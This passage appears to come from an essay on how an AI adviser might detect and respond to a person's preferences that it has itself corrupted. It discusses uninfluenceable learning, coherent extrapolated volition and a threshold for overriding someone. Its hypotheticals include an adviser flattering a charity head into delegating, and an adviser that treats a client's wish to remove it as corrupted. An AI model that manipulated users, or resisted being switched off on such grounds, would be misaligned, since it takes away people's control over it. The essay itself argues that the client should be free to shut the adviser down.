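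An adviser built on this principle would serve what the charity head would have wanted today if nobody had installed it. It would gain nothing by flattering her, which is an improvement on trying to detect flattery later. But it would have to predict how she would have developed without it, and nobody could check that prediction. It would also disregard anything she learned from the records it showed her, because she would not have seen them without an adviser.

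Making a learning process uninfluenceable also reduces people's control over it. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". If they get any of that wrong, the feature that stops the machine from steering the process would also stop people from correcting it.

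### Whether idealised reflection escapes

Some people hope to avoid these problems by asking what a person would want under better conditions than any real person has. The best-known proposal of this kind in AI is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, put forward in 2004. Roughly, the proposal is that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The AI should act where those extrapolated wishes converge.

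Extrapolating what a person would want is different from scoring a course of events by her final preferences, as Kanwal and Tran do. An adviser can't directly flatter the extrapolated person, who need never exist, but it can still flatter the actual person from whom the extrapolation starts.

If the charity head knew more, she would see that her old decisions were better than the adviser made out, and any part of her desire to delegate that rested on that mistake might disappear. Thinking faster might help her notice inconsistencies. But extrapolating her towards the person she wishes she were goes wrong if the adviser has changed who she wishes to be. She now admires people who let go gracefully, so the procedure would make her want to delegate even more.

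It's possible to state what would have to be true for the starting point not to matter. Write $\theta_{\text{before}}$ for the charity head as she was before the adviser, $\theta_{\text{after}}$ for her as she is now, and $E$ for the procedure that extrapolates a person. If

$$E(\theta_{\text{before}}) = E(\theta_{\text{after}})$$

then reflection washes the influence out, and the AI can start with either woman. If the two results differ, the influence has survived the reflection, or honest learning has, and the AI still has to decide which result to use. Starting from the earlier woman means deciding that the year with the adviser shouldn't count, which was the question all along.

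Reflection that starts from corrupted values can still correct them. People who grew up with cruel moral codes have reasoned their way out of them, usually by noticing a conflict with something else they cared about. Idealised reflection therefore has a good chance of correcting partial capture, but a much smaller chance if the influence has reached the values the person would use to reflect.

Yudkowsky's proposal is somewhat protected because it concerns humanity as a whole, and one flattered woman among billions makes little difference. The protection fails if billions of people use the same few advisers. Their extrapolated wishes might then converge because the advisers had pushed them all the same way, and the AI could not tell this from people converging on something true.

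Carroll and colleagues class coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged objective, so someone still has to choose the version of the person whose scores count. They add that people may aspire to states of mind they can't reach, and that accounting for these would require even harder normative judgments. An AI would therefore have to settle many ethical questions before it could begin to extrapolate.

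### What a flag could justify

None of these remedies gives an AI certainty, but some of them could give it grounds to flag a want as possibly corrupted. What it may do next depends on how sure it is and on how much harm it does if it is wrong. If overriding someone does an amount of good $B$ when her want is corrupted and an amount of harm $H$ when it is sound, the expected good exceeds the expected harm only when the chance of corruption $p$ satisfies

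$$p > \frac{H}{B + H}$$

When $B$ and $H$ are equal, overriding someone is worthwhile only if the chance that their wants are corrupted is above 50%. In the invented example, the strongest flag from regret put that chance at 31%, so if an AI overrode everyone it flagged this way, 69 of every 100 people it overrode would have sound wants. If asking a question does a tenth as much good as overriding and a fiftieth as much harm, it is worthwhile above about 17%, so a 31% chance is more than enough to justify asking.

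The question to the charity head should include the facts. The AI, or preferably a trustee, could show her the passages that raised the concern and her own decisions beside the adviser's, then ask what she makes of them. Her answer may be captured like the others, but she may also mention something nobody knew, such as that she has been ill and needed the rest.

Waiting makes sense when a decision is hard to reverse. Dismissing the manager next week instead of today does the charity little harm if the want is sound, and could save a man's job of twenty years if it isn't. The delay is only useful if the adviser doesn't discuss the dismissal with her that week, because otherwise the adviser has more time to influence her.

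The AI can also decline to take part. It might refuse to draft the dismissal letter, explain why, and leave her free to write it herself. Alice's case is easier, since she asked for the refusal in advance and can phone the restaurant herself. But declining can also do harm. Carroll and colleagues warn that cautious policies risk favoring inaction, and if a woman has forgotten how to prepare a budget, an adviser's refusal to help could close the shelters just as a bad decision could. The AI would have to hand the work back to her gradually, or give it to somebody else.

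People do something like this for each other without a settled theory. Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that we can generally help others in ways we find acceptable, even when it is unclear what would really help. A friend who thinks a plan is out of character will ask about it and suggest sleeping on it, and may refuse to lend money for it, but usually won't physically stop the person from going ahead.

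An AI should also stop there because its own influence may be in question. Suppose the charity head decides to get rid of the adviser after talking to a worried trustee. The adviser concludes that the trustee has manipulated her and that her new want is corrupted. It might be right, but an adviser that could act on that conclusion could stop any client from leaving. It may ask her why and offer her the records. If she still wants it gone, it should let her switch it off.
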